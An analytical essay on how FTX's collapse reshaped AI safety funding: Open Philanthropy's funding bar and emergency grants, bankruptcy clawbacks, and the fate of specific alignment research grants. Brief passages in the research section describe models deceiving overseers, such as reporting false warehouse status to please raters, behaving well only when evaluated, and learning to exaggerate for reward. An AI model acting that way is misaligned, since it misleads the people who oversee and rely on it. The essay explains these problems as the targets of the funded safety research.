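Open Philanthropy agreed to help pay for Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford, when FTX's huge commitments had made money look plentiful and lowered the bar for grants. After the collapse, the grant would no longer have met the bar, and Open Philanthropy asked Effective Ventures, the charity that owned the building, to sell it. Berger regretted the grant because it harmed other people's reputations, but he did not think that falling below a later bar made it a mistake. A funder that expects to have twice as much money should make some grants that will look weak if half of that money disappears.

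### Where the bar settled

Karnofsky announced the new bar on 30 January 2023, in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. His team leads had ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some grants by funders linked to FTX. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They sometimes split a grant, because the first million dollars for a project can be worth much more than the second.

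Karnofsky then divided the list into tiers and compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier with what Open Philanthropy could afford. The budget was based on spending down Open Philanthropy's money over 20 to 50 years. With a 5% real return, spending about 8% of the starting capital each year uses it up in 20 years, and spending about 5.5% uses it up in 50. He decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. He called the exercise "very messy" and said it involved a lot of intuition.

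By dollar value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grants from those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% tier 5. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have passed. A commenter counted 142 such grants worth about $235 million, so by Karnofsky's guess about $105 million would have fallen short. Open Philanthropy did not cut its spending by that much, and Karnofsky expected longtermist giving to stay flat or grow because so many good projects now lacked a funder. But he expected to end support for more existing grantees than usual, and said Open Philanthropy generally tried to give them time to plan.

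Several commenters disputed the budget behind the funding bar, asking why Open Philanthropy planned to spread its money over 20 to 50 years if transformative AI might arrive within 20. Karnofsky answered that extra capital could be very useful close to that point, when it would be clearer what to do, and that even a 10% to 25% chance of a later arrival was a reason to keep some back. He had also looked at the next projects on the ranked list and did not think they were strong enough to justify spending faster. These answers are reasonable, but the bar was still partly a choice, because Open Philanthropy could have funded more of the projects that had lost their funding by accepting that its own money would run out sooner.

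### How much its own losses explain

Open Philanthropy's assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost value. In November, Karnofsky cited this loss as a separate reason for a higher funding bar, along with the growth of the community asking for money. He later said he had no good estimate of how far the bar had risen in expected value, since the ranking puts grants in order without measuring how much they differ. Without that estimate, nobody can work out exactly how much each cause contributed to the rise.

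The logarithmic rule gives a rough idea of how much each loss mattered. Suppose that at the end of 2021 Open Philanthropy expected to have 100 units of its own money for these causes, plus 50 from FTX. The market fall cuts Open Philanthropy's 100 to 50, so the total drops from 150 to 100 and each remaining dollar becomes worth 1.5 times as much. FTX's failure then cuts the total from 100 to 50, which doubles the value of each remaining dollar. These figures are invented to match Berger's statement that FTX's collapse at least halved expected funding. On these figures, the losses on shares matter a good deal, but FTX's failure matters more.

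Global health spending is a partial check on how much FTX's collapse raised Open Philanthropy's funding bar, because the Future Fund gave little to global health. In the middle of 2022, months before FTX failed, Open Philanthropy cut a tentative $500 million for charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell to $350 million. Berger wrote that falling assets and "other factors" led it to raise the global health bar roughly twofold, so a large rise was possible without FTX's collapse. The fall in assets probably had less effect on AI safety spending, since Berger also wrote that the value of catastrophic-risk projects varied more widely. Many of them were so far above or below the bar that a moderate change made no difference.

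By March 2024 the assets had recovered about half their losses, but Open Philanthropy kept the higher bar. It planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, provided it could find enough projects that met the bar. If falling assets had been the main reason for the higher bar, the recovery should have lowered it somewhat, although the number of good projects had also been growing by about 50% a year, which would have tended to raise it.

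### Who decided which projects survived

Open Philanthropy's emergency grants limited the damage, at least in technical AI safety. It made fifty grants in six weeks, which is fast, and nobody else with comparable money was offering to consider every affected AI project. But this also moved many funding decisions to one organisation, and those on technical research almost entirely to one person.

Beckstead had run Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking until 2021, when he and two colleagues left for other jobs. Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session from October 2023, confirms that its original alignment grantmakers had gone and that replacements were hard to find. When the Future Fund failed, Cotra handled the emergency grants full-time until about late January 2023, and until that October she was the only person there working mainly on technical AI safety.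 She recalled having to decide too quickly to look into any project in depth. She thought the grants were reasonable bets but was dissatisfied with how little anyone had worked out about how each line of research would help prevent a disaster.

Having to apply to Open Philanthropy instead may have made little difference for many projects, since Beckstead's staff and Open Philanthropy had similar views on what to fund. The projects most at risk were those the Future Fund's own staff had doubted, which accounted for about $6 million of the regrants. They now had to convince a single funder with stricter standards. We can't tell how many failed without a list of the applications Open Philanthropy refused.

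A few commenters on the January announcement suggested spreading these decisions out again by having Open Philanthropy publish its tiers, so that other donors could look for good projects that had narrowly missed funding. The heads of several organisations, including Lightcone Infrastructure, volunteered to have their tiers made public. Others objected that readers would take a verdict on one grant as a verdict on the whole organisation, and that contacting more than a hundred grantees would use up senior staff time. Publishing only the volunteers' tiers would have avoided most of that work, but other donors would have learned little about the projects that most needed their money.

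The shortage of staff lasted longer than the shortage of money. In October 2023 Cotra thought she could easily double technical grants if she had more people to assess them, and she had not had time to open a general application form. Spending later rose. Open Philanthropy reported $40 million in technical AI safety grants for 2024 and was on track for more than $130 million in 2025. Berger wrote in March 2024 that some decisions his staff would recently have made alone would now reflect Moskovitz and Tuna's views. Later that year Good Ventures withdrew from a few areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking.

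## The Center for AI Safety and the bankruptcy estate's claims

Open Philanthropy's emergency grants mainly helped people whose money had not arrived. FTX's new managers, who had to collect as much as they could for its customers and other creditors, asked charities that had already been paid to give donations back. One of the charities they pursued was the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and trains newcomers to the field. It was founded in April 2022, and FTX paid it at least $6.5 million between May and September of that year.

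### What happened to the center's money

In October 2023 the bankruptcy estate asked the court for a subpoena against the Center for AI Safety. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that the estate wanted details of the payments and any contracts behind them, so it may not have known what the money was for. No public document gives a breakdown of the payments or shows whether FTX had promised more.

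According to its 2022 tax return, reproduced by Intellispect, the center hosted a machine learning safety workshop that drew over 140 papers, started a fellowship for philosophers, and ran a contest to detect hidden triggers in neural networks. But it had five employees and spent only $817,000 that year. Open Philanthropy also gave $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop and some competition prizes, according to its grant page. Most of FTX's money was therefore probably meant for later work.

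The center probably still had most of the FTX money when FTX failed. It reported $6.66 million in contributions for 2022 and $5.9 million in cash at the end of the year. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* records a $5.16 million grant awarded that November, but the center seems to have received that money in 2023. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $9,185,729 in payments from Good Ventures to the center in 2023, which is exactly the sum of the November grant and another from April 2023. FTX was therefore the likely source of nearly everything the center received in 2022.

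The center had $5.94 million in total assets at the end of 2022, less than the $6.5 million FTX had given it. If the estate had demanded the full amount then, the center could not have paid without help. Its balance sheet listed only about $100,000 in liabilities, with nothing set aside for a repayment. This may have been correct, since accounting rules require a charity to record a possible loss only when the loss is probable and the amount can be estimated.

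After its November grant, Open Philanthropy gave the center $4.03 million in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety*, and $1.87 million in October as an "exit grant" to cover about one year of operations. Including the money for the fellowship and prizes, its support totaled about $12.5 million, nearly twice what FTX is known to have paid. The exit grant came in the same month as FTX's motion, but no published source links it to the motion.

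The center's work continued and grew. In 2023 the center spent $2.8 million on a cluster of 256 graphics processors that outside researchers could use for free, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. The cluster supported 63 research projects. The center also trained 291 students and continued the philosophy fellowship. By 2024 its revenue was $10.2 million, and Impala reports that no single funder supplied half of it. In Grantable's list, the largest funder after Good Ventures is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which gave $2.5 million over two years. Community foundations often pass on gifts from unnamed donors, so it is hard to tell how many independent sources the center now has.

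The outcome of the dispute with FTX is not public, and no settlement, repayment or lawsuit over the $6.5 million is known. The estate's general deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024, so the claim has probably lapsed unless the estate sued the center before then or the two agreed to extend the deadline.

### How a clawback works

A clawback is a bankruptcy estate's recovery of money that the company paid out before it failed. There are two main kinds of claim, and FTX's grantees worried about both.

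A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, which for FTX meant from about mid-August 2022. It is meant to stop a failing company from paying its favourite creditors ahead of the others, so it fits the repayment of a debt much better than a gift. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who posts as Molly, warned in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022) that the estate would probably ask for money paid in this period. A commenter had heard from lawyers that such claims were "very unlikely" to apply to Future Fund grantees. Both could be right, because the estate could send a demand letter even if its claim was weak.

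A fraudulent transfer claim reaches back further: two years under federal law, and often four under the state laws that an estate can also use. All of FTX's known payments to the center fell within two years. The name is misleading, because the recipient need not have done anything wrong. The estate can win in either of two ways:

- It can show that the company made the payment with the intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors.
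- It can show that the company was insolvent (roughly, that it owed more than it owned) and did not get "reasonably equivalent value" in return. No bad intent is necessary.

The second route is especially dangerous for charities, because a donor by definition gets little or nothing of financial value back.

Suppose an insolvent company gives a charity $1 million, and the charity spends $800,000 of it on salaries before the company fails. The estate can claim the whole $1 million, not just the remaining $200,000, because its claim is for the value of the gift rather than for particular dollars. The employees can normally keep their wages because they gave their labour in exchange. The charity's defence would be that it also gave something in exchange, in good faith, but its work did not put any money back into the company.

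One commenter on Molly's post suggested that FTX had received something for its giving, a better reputation. Another cited a court's explanation of a similar rule, which protects an exchange because the bankrupt company receives new value and so ends up no poorer. On that reasoning, even a good paper on AI safety does nothing for FTX's customers. The reputation argument is not absurd, but a charity would have taken a big risk by relying on it.

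In practice, a charity still benefits from having spent the money. If it has only $200,000 left, it cannot pay $1 million, and suing it might recover little while adding legal fees, so the estate has a reason to settle for less.

The Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998 protects charities from some of these claims. Congress passed it after bankruptcy trustees sued churches over their members' donations. It protects gifts of up to 15% of the donor's gross annual income, and larger gifts if they are consistent with the donor's past giving. But it covers only gifts from individuals, so it did not apply to gifts from FTX or Alameda. At most, it could have protected gifts that Bankman-Fried or his colleagues made from their own money, and only if the donor did not intend to defraud creditors.

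The FTX Foundation's role offered a more promising defence. The foundation was not among the companies that filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, so for many grants the estate had to trace the money from FTX or Alameda through the foundation to the grantee. Someone who receives money through an intermediary can keep it if they gave value for it, acted in good faith and did not know that the original payment could be undone. This defence is good for a contractor who did paid work for a grantee, but much less certain for the grantee, who still has to explain what value it gave.

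### What the estate recovered without suing

*Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024) gives the best overall figures. The court had appointed Cleary to review the many investigations into FTX, and the estate's lawyers gave him a list of more than 1,200 donations. They had contacted over 300 non-profits, which together had received more than $200 million. Without suing anyone, they had collected about $70 million from over 50 of them, or roughly a third of the money from about a sixth of the organisations. These figures cover all causes, and Cleary gives no separate total for AI safety.

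Much of the lawyers' work was to establish that the money had come from FTX. The foundation had paid grants from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the company's. When a non-profit was less cooperative, the lawyers used a bankruptcy rule that lets an estate demand documents before it decides whether to sue. They asked the court to enforce such a demand against only one organisation. Cleary does not name it, but it was very probably the Center for AI Safety.

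The lawyers pursued the largest donations first, then worked down, and concluded that the smallest were not worth the cost of further action. Outsiders did not know the cutoff, so people with small grants could not be sure they were below it. In a post about the examiner's report, Molly wrote that many grantees who had received less than $50,000 had also been sent clawback letters. A person with a $40,000 grant might have needed a lawyer even with little chance of being sued.

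Some large recipients gave everything back. Stanford University said in September 2023 that it would return its FTX gifts in full (Pollard and Randles, 2023). The estate put those gifts at more than $5.5 million and alleged that Bankman-Fried's father, a Stanford law professor, had directed them to the university to win favour with his employer.

### The Effective Ventures settlement

Effective Ventures made the largest known repayment by a charity in the effective altruism movement. Its two legal entities, one British and one American, housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and several other projects. In late 2023 its head, Zachary Robinson, announced in *EV updates* that the two entities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to the total they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

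The American entity paid about $22.54 million of this, and the British one paid $4,246,503. If the examiner's $70 million includes both payments, Effective Ventures accounts for more than a third of it.

In return, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the American entity had received in 2018 and 2019. A forum commenter who had read the court papers thought the American entity had probably concluded that it had no good defence for the 2022 money. The 2018 gifts were safer because most were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, and it would have been harder to prove that Alameda was already insolvent in 2018. This explanation fits the terms well, though Effective Ventures did not publish its legal reasoning.

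Most of the American entity's FTX money was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, according to the same thread. About $750,000 was for the LTFF, so one of the alternatives to the Future Fund had also received FTX money.

Because the projects shared a legal entity, a claim on a grant to one of them could in principle have been paid with a donation meant for another. Robinson said this did not happen, and that all of the money had either come from FTX originally or been put towards the settlement with the original donor's knowledge and support. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying, but Effective Ventures named no donor. If Open Philanthropy did cover a large part, it bore some of the cost of FTX's collapse while already replacing FTX's grants.

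When FTX failed, the British entity held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money, which its trustees set aside early on for repayment. They sought clearance from the National Crime Agency, because handling money that might be the proceeds of crime can be an offence. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that they had acted quickly and met their legal duties, but was more critical of how the charity had managed conflicts of interest. Two trustees had roles at the FTX Foundation or the Future Fund, and it was not always clear which organisation they were acting for. Both resigned during the inquiry.

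Robinson announced at the same time that Effective Ventures would turn its projects into independent organisations over the next one to two years. He said the events of 2022 had made the downsides of centralisation much clearer. Separating the projects protects each one from claims against the others, but it does not stop several of them from depending on the same donor.

### Lawsuits after the examiner's report

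The estate began suing more charities as its deadline approached. Lever's *FTX Wants Calif. Org To Return $5M In Donations* (2024) reported that in May 2024 the estate sued over roughly $5 million in donations connected with Lightcone. That November it filed more than thirty suits within days, several of them against non-profits, according to White's *Not just one bad apple*.

One of these was against Nonlinear, which had offered emergency money to Future Fund grantees two years earlier. The complaint, listed in OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Spartz Philanthropies* (2024), sought $571,000 and was dated 8 November, three days before the second anniversary of the bankruptcy. This is far less than the millions at stake in the earlier cases, so smaller grantees could be sued too.

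The deadline ended the danger for most other grantees. Molly explained in *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* that grantees should be safe if the estate had not sued them and they had not signed a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline while the two sides negotiate. A demand letter alone did not extend the deadline. A commenter in New Zealand thought foreign grantees might still face claims under their own countries' laws, but considered this unlikely for a small grant.

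Existing disputes continued, and Law360 was still covering the recovery of about $28.75 million in donations in mid-2025. The estate's successor, the FTX Recovery Trust, has also fought over $650,000 that Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former FTX Foundation employee, directed to the health nonprofit 1Day Sooner. The money was bonus pay he was owed rather than a foundation grant. He won in January 2026, and the trust appealed, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026).

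### Should grantees return the money anyway?

Many grantees were never likely to be sued, and they had to decide whether they owed the money morally. The case for returning it is that much of it was stolen. If someone gives you a stolen bicycle, you should give it back when the owner turns up, even though you did nothing wrong. In *Funding from FTX*, the Alignment Research Center, which later returned its own grant, applies this reasoning to money that rightly belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, Elizabeth makes the related argument that grantees cannot earn stolen money after the fact by doing good work with it, and that keeping it erodes the trust an economy depends on.

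The best argument against returning the money applies to grants that had already been spent. A researcher who left a job, lived on a grant for six months and did the work no longer has the money. Repaying it would mean using savings or asking a new donor to cover the loss, and neither the researcher nor the new donor stole anything. Charities also have to consider their trustees' duty to spend money on the charity's purposes, which don't usually include compensating the customers of a cryptocurrency exchange. Paying the estate without a good legal reason could therefore itself be improper.

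It also became less clear who would benefit from returned grants. By 2024 the estate expected to repay customers more than the dollar value of their accounts on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, and some grantees argued that returning money was pointless if the victims would be paid in full without it. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the estate valued cryptocurrency at its price in November 2022, when a bitcoin was worth about $17,000. Bitcoin had since risen to several times that, so a customer who had held one bitcoin at FTX could be repaid "in full" and still be much poorer than if they had kept it elsewhere. However, a returned grant would not necessarily have gone to that customer.

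As a compromise, one grantee gave their whole grant to GiveWell's top charities fund and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in poverty, after the deadline passed. Donating the grant avoids profiting from the theft and probably does a great deal of good, but it doesn't compensate the people who lost the money. It makes most sense when the estate won't accept a repayment, as Elizabeth found when nobody answered her emails.

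The case for returning unspent money is strong, but it is much weaker for money already spent on the promised work. ARC found its own decision easy because it had spent little of its grant and other supporters were willing to fill the gap, and it thought the question was harder for organisations without those advantages. The Center for AI Safety seems to have had both advantages at the end of 2022, when most of FTX's money was probably still in its account and Open Philanthropy had just awarded it $5.16 million.

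## Research projects: alignment theory, value learning and the oversight of language models

ARC was one of about 20 AI research projects with a publicly known FTX grant. The grants ranged from $28,000, for a study of how cryptography might help AI safety, to $5 million, which the Future Fund promised Ought for its research assistant. Sorting the grants by research direction helps show whether some lines of work depended on FTX more than others.

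In late July 2022, the fund's two public lists contained 112 grants and investments worth about $91 million, each described in a sentence or two. Nineteen of them, worth about $10.9 million, mainly supported research on AI risk. This count excludes training courses, policy work, community building and career grants to individuals. A few cases are debatable, such as $300,000 for the writer Brian Christian to finish a book on human values and AI. Adding ARC's grant, which was on neither list, brings the total to about $12.2 million.

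### Alignment theory

Most alignment researchers train and test AI systems, but alignment theorists try to prove or calculate how a system will behave. Their results could in principle cover situations nobody has thought to test. The usual worry is that the mathematics only works for systems much simpler than the ones companies build.

ARC, which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano founded in 2021, was known at the time for its work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information it has when people cannot check the answer. Suppose a model is used to guard a warehouse, and a thief tapes a photograph of full shelves over the camera. Even if the model has detected that the shelves are empty, it can learn to answer that they are full if its trainers reward answers that look right to someone watching the footage. The Future Fund also promised $100,000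 for a student competition on this problem.

ARC received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation in 2022. After the collapse, it set the money aside and said it might decide not to return it if FTX's customers and creditors were repaid anyway. By 2024 their repayment looked likely, at least in dollar terms, but ARC still returned the grant that year, minus its legal and administrative expenses.

The replacement almost certainly came from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* records a grant of exactly $1.25 million over two years, dated the month FTX failed. The entry doesn't mention FTX, but a similar match makes coincidence less likely. That month, Open Philanthropy also gave $100,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups, which was the amount the Future Fund had promised it.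 Before the collapse, Open Philanthropy's only recorded grant to ARC was $265,000 in March 2022. ARC kept its budget but now depended much more on Open Philanthropy.

ARC's evaluation team became the independent nonprofit METR in December 2023. ARC continued its theory work and now wants to explain a neural network's behaviour well enough to calculate it without running the network. Researchers normally measure how often a network fails by running it on many inputs and counting the failures, but if it fails once in a million inputs, they need about a million runs to see one failure.

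Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They used its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects the next ones. They started with a known distribution of random inputs and calculated the average activity of each neuron in the first layer, how pairs of neurons vary together and, for more accuracy, finer measures of how the activity departs from a bell curve. They then used these figures to calculate the same figures for the next layer, and so on to the output.

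For a network with *n* neurons in each layer and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². When the target error is small enough, the best of the new methods takes time proportional to *n*/ε², which is faster by a factor of *n*, ignoring constants. In tests on networks with four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, Wu and colleagues beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the event they were estimating became rarer, which matters if the event is a catastrophe.

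However, these networks had random weights, which lack the structure that training gives a language model. The methods also scale worse with depth than sampling does, so the proofs treat the number of layers as fixed, but a language model has many more layers.

Christiano has returned to ARC as executive director. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, which he puts at below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He argues that success would greatly reduce the risk of AI systems taking over, and that ARC may find out within a year if the agenda won't work.

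There is much less information about Lionel Levine's grant, although it was larger. The Future Fund promised Cornell $1.5 million for Levine, students and collaborators in the mathematics department to work on alignment theory. Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research* lists $342,645 for Levine's work on alignment and safety, a little under a quarter of what the Future Fund promised. The entry is undated, so this could be an emergency replacement or an unrelated award. If it was the only other money, Levine's group would have been far smaller than the Future Fund had planned.

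The fund also promised ALTER, an Israeli research organisation, $200,000 to pay a mathematician to work with Vanessa Kosoy for between 18 months and three years. Kosoy is trying to build a mathematical theory of learning agents that would let researchers prove that an agent is safe. ALTER (2026) reports recent work on oversight, including a conference paper that distinguishes systems people can control from those where oversight is mostly nominal. The organisation therefore survived, but this isn't evidence that it received the $200,000 or hired the mathematician.

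### Value learning

Nobody can write down everything they care about, so researchers in value learning try to get AI systems to infer what people want from their choices, corrections or ratings. The Future Fund promised $800,000 to Anca Dragan at the University of California, Berkeley, for work on interactive methods of finding the causes behind people's preferences.

Suppose people rate a robot's trips carrying coffee and prefer the slow ones, but the robot spilled some coffee on every fast trip. The ratings don't show whether people dislike speed or spills, which matters when the robot has to carry a closed bottle. An interactive system could make a fast trip without spilling and ask people to rate it.

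Daniel Brown at the University of Utah was to receive $280,000 to work on the related problem of how to check, with as few tests as possible, whether a system already has the right values. Suppose a person thinks a delivery robot should accept a detour of up to five minutes to avoid a dangerous crossing. They could watch hundreds of deliveries, or offer it a four-minute detour and a six-minute one. If it accepts the four-minute detour and refuses the six-minute one, its limit lies between four and six minutes, and it will agree with the person about every detour outside that range.

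This shortcut works only if a single number can represent the robot's values and the robot behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The second condition is hard to meet with current language models because, as Christiano points out, they can already detect when people are evaluating them. Brown's project included user studies and experiments to test the algorithms, but a user study might not reveal a system that behaves well only during the study.

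The fund also promised two grants that loosely fit this category: $155,000 for a competition in which entrants used human feedback to train agents in Minecraft, and $300,000 for Christian's book. Christian completed an Oxford doctorate in 2026 with a thesis on models of preference, choice and reward, a subject close to the book's.

Open Philanthropy also supported value learning at Berkeley. In February 2022 it gave $1.1 million for work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research centre whose faculty includes Dragan. It later listed a grant to Dragan's group, the InterACT Lab, among grants from 2025. If that grant was made around then, it came too late to be an emergency replacement, but it is good evidence that the lab continued. No later funder is known for Brown's project.

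### The oversight of language models

The largest share of the research money, about $6.5 million, was for language models. As these models take on harder work, the people supervising them become less able to tell good answers from bad ones.

Ought wanted to supervise how a model reaches its answer, as well as the answer itself. Suppose someone asks Elicit, Ought's research assistant, whether a supplement prevents colds. If its developers reward it only for answers users like, it may learn to produce answers that are merely convincing. In a process-based system, the developers break the question into steps, such as finding relevant trials and checking whether each assigned patients at random, and a person can inspect any step.

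A model trained on outcomes may give better answers, and users will then prefer it. A long task can also have more steps than anyone is willing to check. A good research assistant speeds up all kinds of research, including research that makes AI more powerful. The argument for the grant as safety work is therefore strongest if other developers copy Ought's methods, and weaker if the main result is a useful product.

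Ought already had other backers. Open Philanthropy gave it $525,000 in 2018, when it was new, and $1 million in 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*. By July 2022, Ought had received over $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $800,000 from SFF and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to figures that Leo (2022) added to the EA Forum's entry on Ought. The Future Fund's $5 million was more than the total from these three funders.

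The EA Forum entry describes the $5 million as received, but the figure comes from the Future Fund's own list, which recorded promises. No public record shows how much Ought received or whether it returned any. Ought turned Elicit into a separate company in 2023, so the product outlasted the Future Fund. A company can also raise money from investors and customers, which a group working on alignment theory usually can't.

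Gabriel Recchia at Cambridge was promised $380,000 to study whether one model can help people find mistakes in another's reasoning. Recchia planned to train versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to point out flaws in other models' arguments, and then test whether this helped people without expertise judge those arguments correctly. Checking a mistake is often easier than finding it. Someone who would miss an error on the seventh line of a long calculation may see it once a critic points to that line. The test with people was the important part of the proposal because a critic can also be wrong, and a persuasive false objection could make people reject a sound argument.

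Sergey Levine at Berkeley was to study deception and persuasion with a grant of $600,000. The project addressed the risks of combining language models with offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of past behaviour which actions lead to high rewards. For example, a charity might train a model on its old fundraising conversations and reward it for donations. If some fundraisers had raised more money by exaggerating, the model could learn to exaggerate too, without being told to.

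The fund also promised $250,000 in prizes for a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Such tasks help safety researchers find problems that will not disappear as models grow. Open Philanthropy partly replaced this money in December 2022, giving $49,500 for the same contest, about a fifth of the original sum. The organisers may not have needed the rest, since prizes in such contests sometimes go unawarded. The last grant in this group was $230,000 for Peter Hrosso, a researcher who planned to train language models to estimate how likely different answers to a question were.

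Open Philanthropy was already a large funder of this kind of work. In April 2022 it gave $14.5 million to alignment projects that used deep learning, the technique behind language models. Not all of the money was for oversight, but the total was more than twice what the Future Fund promised to language model research in its published grants.

### What happened at the universities

Howcroft, reporting for Reuters, counted at least 20 researchers at top universities who had been awarded more than $100,000 each. University-linked projects accounted for over $13 million across all causes. The Future Fund's lists from late July contain only 14 grants of at least $100,000 to named academics or university laboratories, worth about $7.6 million. Seven of these, worth about $4 million, were for AI. The July lists also have no grant to anyone at Princeton, one of the universities Howcroft named. The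 fund therefore probably published several more university grants between July and November, although Howcroft may have counted some projects differently.

These figures are for awards, and none of the universities Howcroft contacted answered questions about them. The effect on each researcher depended on what the grant paid for. A professor who loses a grant normally keeps a salary and can continue working with fewer students and assistants, but a doctoral student whose grant covers fees and living costs may have to leave.

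Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. He had won a $158,000 Future Fund grant to cover fees of about $33,600 a year and a yearly stipend of £18,000. He expected the money in time for his first bill at the end of term, but it had not arrived when FTX failed. His college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find other funding. He couldn't, so he asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February. Howcroft wrote that he had been forced to drop out, but Kettnaker had kept open the possibility of returning. No public source reports whether he did.

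Kettnaker's case is the clearest evidence that the collapse interrupted someone's research, but the interruption may not have been a loss to AI safety, because philosophy of computer science covers many other subjects.

Researchers who had already received their grants had to worry that the FTX estate might reclaim the money. One student in the United States, who had received over $150,000, told Howcroft that they were trying to return it. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, had heard from about a dozen grantees who had received between $100,000 and $2 million each. None of those he spoke to had received a formal demand by the time of the article, and he said many would wait to see how the case developed.

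The public record for the main research cases looks like this:

| Grantee | Promised | Paid | Returned | Later funding | Work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | $1.25M | $1.25M | Yes, less expenses | $1.25M from Open Philanthropy | Continued |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell | $1.5M | Not known | Not known | $342,645 from Open Philanthropy, undated | Not known |
| Anca Dragan, Berkeley | $800,000 | Not known | Not known | Open Philanthropy grant to the lab, probably 2025 | Lab continued; project not known |
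| Daniel Brown, Utah | $280,000 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Ought | $5M | Not known | Not known | Not known | Elicit continued |
| Gabriel Recchia, Cambridge | $380,000 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Sergey Levine, Berkeley | $600,000 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Korbinian Kettnaker, Cambridge | $158,000 | Nothing by the collapse | Nothing to return | None by 31 January 2023 | Interrupted |

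Cotra made 50 emergency grants, mostly to academics, so some of these researchers may have received money that is hard to trace. A copy of Open Philanthropy's list of 2022 grants shows none to Brown, Recchia or Sergey Levine, but Cotra was still working on the emergency in January 2023.

### Did any research direction shrink?

Open Philanthropy supported every main direction in 2022 before FTX failed, but by very different amounts:

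| Direction | Published Future Fund grants | Amount promised | Examples of Open Philanthropy support in 2022 before the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and behaviour of language models | 5 | $6.5M | $14.5M for alignment projects using deep learning |
| Alignment theory | 3, plus ARC | $1.8M, or $3.1M with ARC | $265,000 to ARC |
| Value learning | 4 | $1.5M | $1.1M for work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
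| Forecasting and risk assessment | 3 | $0.9M | $2M to Epoch and $365,000 to AI Impacts |
| Robustness and hidden triggers | 2 | $0.1M | $343,000 to Carnegie Mellon |
| Other | 2 | $0.1M | |

Alignment theory was probably the research area most exposed to FTX's collapse. Known FTX grants for it came to more than ten times the only clearly theoretical grant that Open Philanthropy had made that year. Open Philanthropy then seems to have replaced ARC's FTX money in full, which removed about 40% of the potential loss. If alignment theory shrank because of FTX, it most likely did so at Cornell and ALTER, where nobody has published what happened to the money.

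Alignment theory is still a small part of the field. Shallow Review, a 2025 survey of technical AI safety, lists five papers under the heading that covers ARC's approach and four on proving that a safety method works given enough resources, compared with 16 on improving a model's behaviour after its initial training, which most of the industry funds. Christiano argues that the safety community undervalues ARC's kind of research. He was recruiting for ARC when he wrote this, but the paper counts are at least consistent with his view.

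None of this shows that the collapse reduced theoretical research. There is no comparable count for 2022, and language models improved so quickly afterwards that many researchers would have moved towards studying them anyway. Companies also have stronger commercial reasons to fund research on controlling their own models than to fund work in mathematics departments.

Academics now have other places to apply. The Alignment Project, a grant programme led by UK AISI, made 60 awards in its first round. *FAR.AI Grant Program* describes a scheme that supports academics on topics such as explaining the decisions of AI systems that outperform people. The scheme relies on a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy, so it adds new people to choose projects more than new sources of money. For now it considers only researchers whom established experts nominate, so an outsider like Lionel Levine, whom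 the Future Fund found through its open call, could not apply directly.

The losses are hard to judge mainly because the FTX Future Fund never published many of its grants. The July lists seem to include nearly all the AI grants the fund had made through its open call by June, but only about 20 of its 60 AI regrants. The missing 40 or so were worth roughly $3.5 million and could have funded anything from interpretability to student stipends.

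The lists also have no obvious match for the one AI grant that the staff made on their own initiative, which was worth about $5 million. The Center for AI Safety, which FTX began paying in May 2022, is a plausible recipient, but no public source confirms it. Later grants such as Kettnaker's are also missing from the July lists. McAleese's estimate of $32 million for AI safety is well over twice the total of the identifiable AI grants in those lists, so it must use a broader definition or a later version of the lists.

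The gaps are large enough to change how the research directions rank by promised funding. For example, if the unidentified $5 million grant was for theory, FTX had promised more to theory than to language models.

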